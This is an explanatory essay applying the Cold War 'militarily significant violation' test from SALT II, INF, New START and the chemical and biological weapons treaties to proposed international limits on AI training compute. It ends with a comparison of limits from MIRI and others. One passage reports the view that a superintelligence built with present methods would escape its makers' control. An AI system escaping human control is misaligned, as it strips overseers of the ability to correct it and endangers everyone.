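# How Large a Violation Must Be Caught: The "Militarily Significant" Criterion Applied to AI Agreements

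## What the criterion says and the AI terms it needs

In arms control, verification means gathering evidence on whether the other parties to an agreement are complying with it. Satellites, seismographs and inspectors all miss things, so a government that signs an agreement has to decide how much undetected cheating it can tolerate. In the 1970s and 1980s, American officials usually focused on "militarily significant" violations, meaning those large enough to change the balance of power or defeat the purpose of the agreement. Monitoring had to catch these early enough for the injured party to respond, though it might miss smaller ones.

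Researchers have since proposed agreements to limit the development of artificial intelligence, for instance by capping the computing that goes into a single AI system. Monitors of these agreements would face a similar difficulty, because they could not account for every chip in a foreign country and would need to know how many missing chips were too many.

### The wording

Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known statement of the test in July 1979. He was defending SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, quotes him from the committee's report. Brown said Soviet planners faced a "double bind". Cheating on a scale small enough to stay hidden "would not be militarily significant", so it would hardly justify the political risk. The United States would detect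 any cheating "serious enough to affect the military balance" in time to do whatever was needed.

Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, made a second statement at the National Press Club on 15 December 1987, during the ratification debate over the INF Treaty. The 1987 treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Nitze's remarks are in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on INF Monitoring* (1988), whose title refers to the deputy director of central intelligence rather than to Nitze. He said that verification should show whether the other side had exceeded the limits "in any militarily significant way", and should reveal such a breach in time for a response. He added that the ability to detect and respond also deters cheating.

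Neither man put a figure on the chance of detection. *SALT II*, a 1979 paper in the CIA's reading room, came a little closer by setting the standard at a high chance of timely discovery. It also called for warning of less drastic behaviour, such as trends that would show a Soviet intention to abandon the treaty's restraints. On that reading, a monitor watches for preparations as well as for the finished secret force.

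### Four parts of one test

The test combines four judgments, and a monitoring system can fail on any of them.

Someone must first decide on the significance threshold, which is the smallest violation that matters, measured in whatever unit the agreement uses, such as missiles or tonnes of plutonium. The official formulas did not specify this threshold. Krass points out that Americans who agreed on the words "strategic balance" disagreed about what a marginal lead in weapons was good for, and so about how large a lead should worry them.

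A monitoring system's detection floor is the smallest violation it would probably find, so setting the floor means choosing a probability of detection. Physicists can sometimes calculate the probability that a system will detect a given violation, but not how high that probability ought to be. For an underground nuclear explosion of a given size, they use the background noise at each seismograph and the rate at which signals weaken with distance. Krass contrasts a monitor who insists on a 90 per cent chance of detection with one who reckons that a 30 per cent risk of exposure would deter most cheats, and he finds no objective way to choose between them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that specialists avoided the word "verifiability", which implied an unattainable absolute, and instead graded their confidence on a five-step scale from high to very low.

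Warning time is the interval between detecting a violation and the violator gaining the advantage it seeks. Brown relied on it in April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran. The New York Times reported his estimate that America would need about a year to regain adequate monitoring of the planned treaty. He thought the gap tolerable because Soviet cheating would take a "period of years" to complete. His argument depended on America restoring its monitoring faster than the Soviets could cheat, so it would have failed against a faster Soviet programme even if American monitoring had been just as good.

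A warning is useful only if the government receiving it can respond. A government may be unable to do so because it has no spare missiles, or because its legislature spends months disputing the evidence. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency therefore counted the ease of responding among the factors that decide how much verification a treaty needs, along with the hostility between the parties, the risk from possible violations and the political benefits of the treaty.

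Suppose two rival countries, A and B, agree to keep no more than 500 missiles each. A's military staff judges that 100 extra missiles would give B a usable advantage. B can secretly build five a month, so it would need 20 months to build them. A's monitors have a 90 per cent chance of discovering the hidden force by the time it reaches 40 missiles, in month 8, which leaves 12 months of warning. A needs nine months to bring reserve missiles back into service, so the monitoring is good enough, with three months to spare. Each later row of the table changes only one assumption.

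| Case | Hidden missiles that matter | Month B reaches that number | Month A's monitors find the force | Warning time | Time A needs to respond | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 20 | 8 | 12 months | 9 months | Yes |
| A smaller force would matter | 60 | 12 | 8 | 4 months | 9 months | No |
| Monitors reach 90 per cent only at 80 missiles | 100 | 20 | 16 | 4 months | 9 months | No |
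| B builds ten a month | 100 | 10 | 4 | 6 months | 9 months | No |
| A has closed its production line | 100 | 20 | 8 | 12 months | 15 months | No |

In the fourth row, the monitors find the force in month 4, sooner than in the starting case, but still too late for A. The result in the third row depends on how much certainty A demands. If the monitors have an even chance of finding 40 missiles, a government content with even odds would accept the treaty, and a more cautious one would refuse it on the same evidence. If B hides 30 missiles and stops there, A may never find them, but A's own staff considers a violation of that size unimportant.

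Krass describes a common way to put size and probability together:

risk = probability that a violation succeeds × harm if it does

A trivial violation carries little risk even when it is easy to hide, while a sudden large build-up carries a serious risk even when it would probably fail. Analysts can estimate the probability in the formula for some weapons, but Krass doubts that anyone can put a number on the military gain from a successful violation or the political cost of getting caught.

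### Why officials did not ask for perfect detection

Although evidence can prove that a country has cheated, no amount of evidence can prove that it has not, because a violation may always remain undetected. A government that demands such proof will therefore reject every agreement, however good the monitoring. One senator told Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would react to hearing that her husband had been "adequately faithful". Brown answered that it would depend on the alternative. Krass applies this answer to arms control, where the alternative was no agreement.

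Perfect detection would also have exposed American secrets. Nitze conceded that the Soviet Union might hide an INF missile on its territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered hope of a guarantee, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right on American soil. He thought the guarantee unnecessary because the Soviet army could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without the United States noticing, and without those activities the missiles would not amount to a usable force. Belcher (1988), in *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*, reports that Nitze repeated the point to the Senate the following month, saying the Soviets could keep a militarily significant secret force "only at great cost and risk".

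Stricter monitoring also produces more false alarms, because a system sensitive enough to detect every minor irregularity will detect many innocent ones. Intelligence analysts and diplomats must then deal with each. Krass thinks stricter monitoring can therefore create as many problems as it solves, particularly between governments that already suspect each other.

Brown's double bind assumes that violations become easier to detect as they become more significant. This held fairly well for missiles in 1979, because both sides already had so many weapons that only a very large effort could shift the balance, and such an effort is hard to conceal. The double bind would fail where a small, quiet effort could yield a decisive advantage, because a significant violation might then go undetected. How far AI resembles missiles in this respect depends largely on computing.

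### The AI terms

Developers make an AI model in a training run. Computers feed the model large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The biggest runs use many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The trained model is a set of files that anyone who has them can copy.

The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total for a run can reach figures such as 10^26. The similar term "FLOP per second" refers to a chip's speed, the number of these operations it can perform each second.

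Because chips differ, analysts convert them into a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, or roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. A newer chip that is three times as fast at that precision counts as three. Chips in a real training run fall short of their top speed, partly because they wait for data from one another, so the conversion includes a utilisation rate:

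training compute = number of H100-equivalents × 10^15 × utilisation × seconds

A 30-day run on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation comes to about 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 would need 300 days to reach the same total. A cheat can therefore use fewer chips by running them for longer. The smaller cluster is easier to hide, but it has to stay hidden ten times as long, which gives monitors more opportunity to find it before the run ends.

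The chips sit in data centres, buildings with the electricity supply, cooling and networking to run them together. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers them promising to monitor because they are physical, use a lot of power and depend on a concentrated supply chain. But the same chips may serve commercial products one week and intelligence analysis the next. Locating a data centre therefore does not show what its chips are being used for, and inspecting it closely may expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

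A compute threshold is an amount of computing, written into a rule, above which an activity is banned, licensed or monitored. It may differ from the significance threshold. Under a ban on runs above 10^26 FLOP, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 would break the rule but might change nothing important. A run below the compute threshold might matter a good deal if better algorithms let its developers get more from the same computing.

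Declared compute is the capacity a party has reported to the monitors, and undeclared compute is the rest. In Daley's example of a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China, each country would have to announce in advance any training run above a set size on the chips the agreement covers. A joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories. A party could cheat by using chips missing from the inventory or by misreporting what its declared chips are doing. Because these violations leave different traces, monitors would need to search for hidden facilities to catch the first and check the workloads of known facilities to catch the second.

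Daley asks much the same questions about this agreement that Brown and Nitze faced: how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. He expects instruments to narrow the range of reasonable answers and governments to choose within it, as they did in the test-ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. His timing requirement is stricter than any in the missile debates. If monitors discover a forbidden run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. He therefore wants checks during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as tighter inspection or a suspension of market access.

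### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026 no agreement between governments limits AI training, so a monitor has no agreed figure to enforce. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's November report on the talks, no written statement released afterwards contains that agreement.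 In a paper of 24 November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and other scholars from both countries (2026) examine how broad goals for AI could become specific claims that each country can check. They conclude that the possible methods differ in maturity, and that workable arrangements still need research and testing.

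## How past treaties put a size on a significant violation

During talks on limiting troops in Central Europe, an American official dismissed a plan to post observers on roads and railways, saying the Soviet Union could fly in soldiers dressed as civilians on Aeroflot airliners. Krass recounts this in *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his book for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. He notes that the official did not say how many tens of thousands of disguised soldiers it would take to upset the military balance.

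To supply that number, an analyst has to name the balance that the treaty protects, such as America's ability to retaliate after a Soviet attack, and then model how increasing amounts of cheating would alter it. The smallest violation that would make a real difference is the significance threshold. The analyst then compares this threshold with the detection floor. The treaty passes the officials' test if monitors would probably find a violation much smaller than the threshold, with time left to respond.

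One American scenario followed most of this procedure. In it, the Soviet Union hid 500 long-range missiles, each with several warheads, in plain buildings that American photo-interpreters would mistake for light industry. A surprise attack with these missiles would then destroy the American missile silos, leaving the United States too weak to dare retaliate. The scenario therefore specified a balance (the survival of the silos) and a number (500 missiles), but Krass thought it failed because the missiles would be too hard to hide. Each would be 25 to 30 metres long. Moving finished missiles from a central factory would be too risky, so crews would have to assemble them in scattered sheds, and the warheads, command links and staff would also need hiding. Soviet leaders would run an unknown risk of exposure at every stage, and would then have to gamble that Washington would not use its remaining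 weapons.

Krass generalized from this that the more a violation mattered, the harder it would be to keep secret, because a large one would take years and involve many people. Brown's double bind had assumed the same rule. Krass offered it as a working hypothesis, to stand until someone produced a plausible counterexample.

### New START: why hundreds of extra warheads would not matter

The New START treaty, which Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. On 30 July 2010, Robert Gates, the US Secretary of Defense, wrote to the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the military significance of possible Russian cheating. Associated Press (2010) obtained the letter in September, after the Pentagon blacked out one paragraph and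 declassified the rest. Gates wrote that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and General Kevin Chilton, who commanded the nuclear forces, shared his assessment.

*Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the committee's report on the treaty, quotes the main passages. Gates and the military chiefs judged that Russia could not cheat in a militarily significant way. Warheads above the limit would have "little or no effect" on America's assured second strike, its ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and extra warheads would only marginally reduce the survival of the silo-based missiles.

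A simple calculation shows why. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, described the planned American force at a hearing on 20 July, of which there is a transcript in U.S. Strategic Command's *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee* (2010). It would have up to 420 silo missiles with one warhead each, up to 240 submarine missiles and up to 60 nuclear bombers. Those maximums add up to 720, so suppose the Pentagon keeps 400 silo missiles to stay within the 700 limit. The treaty counts each bomber as one warhead, which leaves the submarines with:

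1,550 − 400 − 60 = 1,090 warheads

Suppose half of these, 545, are at sea when Russia attacks, and ignore the bombers. Russia fires two warheads at each silo, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it. A silo has a 4 per cent chance of surviving both (0.2 × 0.2), so 16 of the 400 survive and the United States has 561 warheads left to retaliate with. If Russia has hidden 500 extra warheads, it can fire a third at every silo. About three silos survive instead of 16, and the United States has 548 warheads left. Exceeding the limit by almost a third has reduced the retaliation by about 2 per cent. Russia's actual gain from cheating is even smaller, because if it had obeyed the treaty it would still have 750 warheads left after the first attack and could use some of those on the silos.

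The treaty's inspections supply the other half of the comparison. Up to ten times a year, American inspectors could visit a base for missiles, submarines or bombers. At a missile base they could pick one missile and count its warheads. Suppose Russia has 400 missiles and hides its extra warheads by loading three more than it has declared onto some of them. If a fraction *f* of the missiles carry extras and the inspectors pick at random, then:

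chance of finding at least one in *n* inspections = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

| Extra warheads | Missiles carrying them | Chance of finding one in a year | American warheads left after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 561 |
| 12 | 4 | 10% | 561 |
| 120 | 40 | 65% | 557 |
| 500 | 167 | Over 99% | 548 |

Russia could probably keep a dozen extra warheads for a year without being caught, but it would gain nothing from them. It would almost certainly be caught with 500, and even that many would gain it very little.

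Real inspections are less clear-cut than the formula. The U.S. Senate committee noted that if some missiles of a type legally carry more warheads than others, one missile with too many might be a clerical error. Several such finds would suggest systematic cheating, though even then it could be hard to prove. Russia could also put the extra warheads on submarines or mobile missiles that were away from base during the visit, but these have to return for maintenance. To detect missiles at secret sites, which inspectors would not count, the United States relied on satellites, a serial number for every missile, and 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory. The committee conceded that it would still be difficult to know for certain how many deployed warheads, or mobile missiles in storage, Russia had.

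It still called the treaty effectively verifiable, partly because Russia was building missiles and submarines slowly. At the rate of the previous 15 years, Russia was unlikely to have enough spare missiles for a significant secret force in the next 10 to 15. The United States could also respond quickly. It planned to deploy its missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry and keep spare warheads in storage to load if needed, and it could send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert. But Bond (2010), in *New START Treaty*, told the Senate that he could not support the treaty because of what he had learned from classified intelligence.

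Senator John McCain had raised a different objection at the July hearing. When Chilton agreed with a State Department finding that Russian cheating would have little if any effect, McCain asked why the United States should have a treaty at all. Chilton replied that he meant only the effect on his ability to deter an attack. McCain then asked about a Russia with two or three times as many weapons as the United States. Chilton said that inspections would reveal a build-up of that size and that Russia would in effect have abandoned the treaty. Miller added that any cheating would be politically significant.

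McCain had a point. In the calculation above, a Russia with 4,650 warheads, three times the limit, could destroy every silo and would still face 545 warheads at sea. If only the ability to launch a second strike matters, no number of extra warheads is significant, so there must be another reason to limit them. Chilton's was that without inspections he would have to assume the worst about Russian numbers, and the United States might then buy weapons it did not need. In the passages of his letter that the committee quotes, Gates gives no figure for a significant violation and establishes only that it would be larger than anything Russia could hide.

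The tolerance also depends on the size and type of the forces. The Heritage Foundation's *New START*, a critique of the treaty's verification, points out that the same amount of cheating matters more as arsenals shrink. Suppose each side had only 100 warheads, all on single-warhead missiles in silos. An attack with one warhead per silo would leave the victim 20 missiles. If the attacker had hidden another 100 warheads, it could fire two at each silo and leave only four. This hidden force, one-fifth the size of the one in the previous example, would cut the retaliation by 80 per cent. A new way of finding submarines could have a similar effect on large arsenals without breaking the treaty.

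### Chemical weapons: the one-ton condition

In 1997 the Senate considered a numerical threshold for detecting violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and storage of chemical weapons. The resolution to ratify the treaty came with 33 conditions, and the Senate negotiators and the White House had agreed on 28 of them. Condition 33, one of the five still in dispute, would have barred the United States from joining until the President could certify "high confidence" in detecting the illicit production or storage of a single metric ton of chemical agent within a year of the violation. It specified a size, a time limit and a level of confidence expressed in words, so it was more complete than anything Brown or Nitze had offered.

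Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and an opponent of the convention, presented the resolution that contained the condition. Richard Lugar, a fellow Republican, led the argument against it on 23 April, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (1997). He called it a "killer condition" because no President could ever make the certification it required. American intelligence agencies had testified that detecting the production of small quantities would be very difficult.

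Lugar also denied that one ton was militarily significant. Iran and Iraq had used tens of tons a month against each other in the 1980s without altering the course of their war. At 30 tons a month, one ton would have lasted a day. Studies for the Defense Department had found that an enemy would need several hundred to a thousand tons to seriously disrupt American supply lines. A country would have to make 25 tons a month to accumulate even 300 tons within a year, and a plant that size would be much easier for intelligence agencies to detect than one making a single ton.

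General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, declined to suggest a better number. He testified that the militarily significant quantity was "totally scenario dependent", varying with the military objective, the weather, the terrain, the number of troops, the type of agent, the means of delivery and the defences of the force under attack. He accepted that one ton could have a real political impact, especially if terrorists used it on unprotected people. The same ton could therefore be negligible against soldiers with masks and suits but catastrophic in a crowded city, so no single threshold for the whole convention could fit both cases.

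Shalikashvili thought monitors should look beyond tonnage. An army that wants to use a chemical agent also needs munitions to put it in, facilities for handling it and troops who have trained with it. Each of these would violate the convention and give the United States grounds to demand a challenge inspection, a visit to a site that a member suspects. Nitze had reasoned similarly about hidden missiles. The argument works well for armies but less well for terrorists, who can do without most of these things.

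Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed the convention, objected that its supporters were arguing against a demand for perfect verification that nobody had made. His speech in the Congressional Record quotes a declassified 1993 intelligence estimate, which rated the ability to monitor compliance as "severely limited" for the rest of the decade and warned that a determined country could use the delays and access rules in challenge inspections to preserve "a small, secret program". Kyl also doubted that detecting a violation would have much effect, since action against the violator would need a three-quarters vote and the convention set no fixed penalty.

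The passages Kyl quoted do not include an estimate of how many tons such a programme might produce. Without that figure, the senators could not compare the detection floor with the several hundred tons in the Defense Department studies. Lugar was confident that intelligence agencies would notice a country preparing to use chemical weapons on the battlefield, which is compatible with Kyl's warning that they might miss a small stockpile. In the end the Senate struck out condition 33 and approved the convention by 74 votes to 26 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997).

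The episode also shows that the choice of threshold can decide whether a treaty survives. One ton was far below what the agencies could reliably detect and hundreds of times below the amount that mattered on a battlefield. Requiring monitors to find that little would have defeated the convention over violations that most commanders could have tolerated.

### Biological weapons: an amount too small to look for

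A country that keeps a small culture of germs can grow a large quantity in a few weeks, so a limit in tons or litres would do little good. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons outright but includes no system of inspections. A group of member states spent six and a half years drafting a protocol to add one. On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, told the group in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft, even with changes.

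In USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley started from the number of places where someone could make a biological agent, and did not say how much of it would be significant. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Almost any site that did biological work on some scale could switch to weapons. Chemical weapons production had been easier to monitor because economics confined the manufacture of the main ingredients to a limited number of plants, and the toxic and corrosive materials required recognisable equipment. Inspectors could visit all of those plants regularly, and finding an undeclared one would itself be suspicious.

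Under the draft protocol, countries would have declared only some of their biological sites, and inspectors would have visited only some of those. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. A weapons programme at a randomly chosen site would have a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit in any one year. If the government chose an undeclared site, the programme would face no routine visits. Mahley added that inspectors who reached a site with a weapons programme would have almost no chance of discovering anything useful. American officials had also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give accurate or complete information.

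Apart from his argument about detection, Mahley feared that inspectors would expose the trade secrets of American companies and details of the US biological defence programme, which was the largest that any participant had described. A government with less to protect might have accepted weak inspections as better than none, as most did. Pearson, Dando and Sims record in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol* that, in the days before Mahley spoke, statements on behalf of more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had backed the text as the basis for agreement. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001), they called the American decision a huge mistake based on illogical assessments.

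The Soviet Union had meanwhile supplied the sort of counterexample Krass had asked for. It broke the convention on an enormous scale through Biopreparat, a network that developed and produced biological weapons under the cover of civilian work. The U.S. Senate committee recalled in 2010 that the United States could do little about the violation except publicise the evidence and prepare for biological attacks in case of war. Publicity hurt Soviet prestige, and the network eventually closed or moved to acceptable work. The violation was large and significant but not obvious, because the same buildings and equipment could have served a peaceful purpose. Krass had assumed objects like missiles, which have no innocent use. The absence of inspections also helped the Soviet Union, so the case does not show that a well-monitored country could have hidden as much.

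### What makes a threshold workable, and what AI may lack

Four conditions made the New START judgment fairly easy. Both countries had large stocks of weapons, and Russia could expand its stock only slowly. Analysts could estimate the effect of an extra warhead, and American forces could retaliate even after a surprise attack. Chemical weapons met these conditions only in part, and biological weapons hardly at all. An AI agreement might meet some of the conditions, depending on what it limits.

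Large stocks make small violations unimportant. In an agreement between countries that each own a great many AI chips, a few hundred hidden chips would change the total very little. If an agreement instead banned a type of AI model that nobody had yet built, every party would start from zero, and the first secret model could matter as much as the first nuclear bomb in a world without any. Copying would add to the problem, because a trained model's files can be duplicated cheaply, without the work of building each additional missile.

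Chip factories and data centres take a long time to build, which gives monitors a chance to notice them. But a country that already has the chips can move them from commercial work to a forbidden training run without building anything, much as a vaccine plant might switch to making weapons. On a large enough cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about a month. By contrast, the Senate committee considered a period of 10 to 15 years when it judged Russia's ability to build a secret missile force.

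The link between quantity and military effect is probably the weakest of the four for AI. An analyst can convert chips and time into FLOP with simple arithmetic. Estimating a model's abilities from FLOP is harder, because they also depend on the algorithms and the data. Estimating military advantage from those abilities is harder still, and may involve as many circumstances as Shalikashvili listed for chemical weapons. Negotiators could still set a figure in FLOP, but they could not derive it from military effect the way they can estimate the effect of a third warhead on a silo.

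AI also has no obvious counterpart to the submarine at sea. A country could keep chips and engineers in reserve, ready to resume training if a rival cheated, much as the Pentagon kept spare warheads. That would help only if the country could catch up before the rival used its lead. Existing nuclear forces might also limit some of the harm from a violation, because a rival with a better model would still face retaliation, unless the model helped it find submarines or disable command systems. Another country's reserves, however large, would offer little protection against a model that its own makers cannot control.

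## Choosing which advantage an AI agreement must deny

Gates could dismiss extra Russian warheads because he had a definite purpose to judge them against, preserving America's ability to retaliate. Proposed AI agreements differ in purpose. Some would only give rivals notice of large training runs, while others would cap the size of runs or slow research. The most ambitious would halt progress before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. A secret run that defeated the purpose of one agreement might hardly matter under another, so negotiators have to agree on the purpose before they can decide how large a violation must be to count as significant.

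### What a cheater would gain

Under Daley's agreement, the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could train whatever they liked. He calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but says it makes surprises less harmful. A country that hides a run deprives its rival of warning, so it is natural to measure the violation in days or months of warning lost. Suppose the rules require 60 days' notice and country B plans a 90-day run. If B declares it, country A has 150 days before the model exists. If B hides it and A's monitors discover it on the 60th day of training, A has 30 days. The violation is significant if A needs 45 days to prepare, perhaps by repairing weak points in its computer networks, and tolerable if A needs 20. The size of the run still matters, because a run too small to produce anything new would give A nothing to prepare for.

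Daley thinks the bargain is plausible only while neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. If a large enough lead would decide the contest, the leading country would have little reason to give warning, and its rival could hardly risk losing even a few weeks of warning.

Under a cap on training size, the gain from cheating depends on why the parties wanted the cap. If they wanted to stay level with each other, the cheater gains a lead, which analysts can measure in months. If the largest runs would have grown fivefold a year without the agreement, a secret run at five times the cap would give the cheater roughly the model that everyone would otherwise have had a year later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese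 company might catch up in about six months, which is half that one-year lead.

The parties might instead want a cap because they think large models are dangerous. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" for this reason, fearing harms from biological weapons to a permanent loss of human control. Monitors of such a cap would ask whether a secret run had produced a dangerous ability, even if the cheater was still behind its rivals. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer a limit on computing over tests for dangerous abilities, since a test can miss a failure that nobody has thought of. They also warn that a developer could split a large run into many small ones below the cap. Monitors would have to add up all the computing behind the finished model.

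A slowdown of research needs yet another measure, because the cheater may never carry out a large training run. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of its computing that an AI company uses to make its models more capable. Their example company uses 64 per cent this way, and they consider a cap of 15 per cent, with independent auditors checking what each company reports. Experiments, data generation and the company's own use of its models all count towards the cap if they make models more capable. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. A company could cheat by hiding chips or by recording research as customer service, which would shorten that delay.

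To see how many chips that might take, suppose a company with a million H100-equivalents is allowed to use 150,000 for capabilities research but secretly uses another 150,000. If progress is proportional to computing, the company does two years' research in one year and gains a 12-month lead. If progress rises only with the square root of computing, it does about 17 months' research and gains about five months. Negotiators who could tolerate a three-month lead after the first year could therefore tolerate about 37,500 hidden chips on the first assumption and 84,000 on the second.

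The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind that proposal, has also described a much longer slowdown. In *AI 2040*, a scenario written to recommend and test the group's policies, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Companies in many countries then improve their models slowly and openly, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, reports the group's calculation that a government hiding 1.5 per cent of its chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By then, the deal should have served its purpose. On this reasoning, a secret project is significant if it would gain that advantage before the deal has served its purpose. In *additional research for plan a*, the group concedes that its members had different intuitions about secret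 projects and remain substantially uncertain.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want a halt that could last for decades, led by the United States and China. Their draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Even a country that cheated might gain nothing lasting, since Scher and colleagues expect a superintelligence built with present methods to escape its makers' control. They point out that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is credited with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. A halt could not survive even one country building superintelligence. Monitors would therefore have to judge how close a violation came to a dangerous capability, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. To address this, the draft presumes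 that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Relative and absolute significance

These agreements rely on two measures of harm. Relative significance is how far a violation moves one party ahead of the others. Absolute significance depends on whether the violation produces a capability that is dangerous no matter who has it. An advance-notice agreement, or a cap meant to keep rivals level, mainly needs the relative measure, while a halt needs the absolute one. A slowdown needs both if its members fear each other as well as the technology.

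Suppose a country two years behind the leaders secretly trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model can guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. The leading countries already have models with this ability and keep them under guard. The cheater has not overtaken any of them, so the violation's relative significance is close to zero. But the violation is grave by the absolute measure, because the cheater keeps the model on a poorly protected university network, where a terrorist group could copy it.

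Suppose one of the two leading countries secretly spends the same 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a model that writes software for air defences. That country can then adapt its radars to a new kind of attack within days, while its rival takes months. This could decide a war, so the model's relative significance is high. Its absolute significance is slight, because if both countries had the model, each could adapt as fast as the other and nobody would be endangered. A monitor who knew only the size of the two runs could not tell them apart.

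The choice of measure also affects whether a violation becomes less serious over time. Suppose a country hides 100,000 H100-equivalents while its rival lawfully owns 10 million. The hidden chips equal 1 per cent of the rival's stock, but only 0.1 per cent once that stock grows to 100 million. The violation has become less serious by the relative measure, much as a few extra warheads matter less to a country with a large arsenal. Scher and colleagues reject this reasoning for a halt, arguing that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. The 100,000 chips could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month, a hundred times the limit in their draft.

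A halt also gives a secret project more time than a slowdown does. Lawful developers stop advancing, so even a slow project will eventually pass them. During a slowdown, lawful models keep improving, and a secret project has to outpace them with far fewer chips.

Governments would also have to respond differently. A country that discovers a rival taking the lead can resume its own training and try to catch up. But if the rival's model is dangerous no matter who has it, catching up would only create a second dangerous model. The useful response is to stop the training run, so the warning time ends when training does, or perhaps earlier if a half-trained model is already dangerous. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and escalate to disrupting the project if necessary. They want chips gathered in monitored facilities partly so that other countries could disable them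 more easily.

### Why the proposed limits differ a thousandfold

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways of verifying them. Four specify limits on training: the papers by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table gives the limits as Koopmanschap and Barten list them. The last column gives the number of H100-equivalents that would reach each ban's threshold in 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

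| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing, registration or monitoring above | Chips to reach the ban in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | About 1,000 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None listed | About 10,000 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 million |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1 million |

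In each of the three proposals with two limits, the ban is set a hundred times higher than the point where oversight begins. The proposals differ in how high they set both limits. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be illegal under MIRI's draft, but Aguirre's example would not require the developer to register it.

Different fears explain some of the spread, but less than one might expect. Al Ramiah and colleagues worry about a wide range of harms, including disinformation and cyberattacks. Aguirre's subtitle calls for closing the gates to superintelligence, which MIRI also wants to prevent, yet the two are a thousandfold apart. Most of that gap must come from different margins for error.

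Scher and colleagues set their limit below the level at which they expected danger, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic. They also wanted a buffer in case better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing. The limit is below what developers had already used. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Because many of those models are freely available, the draft includes a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on training them further. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required navies to scrap warships they already had, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels.

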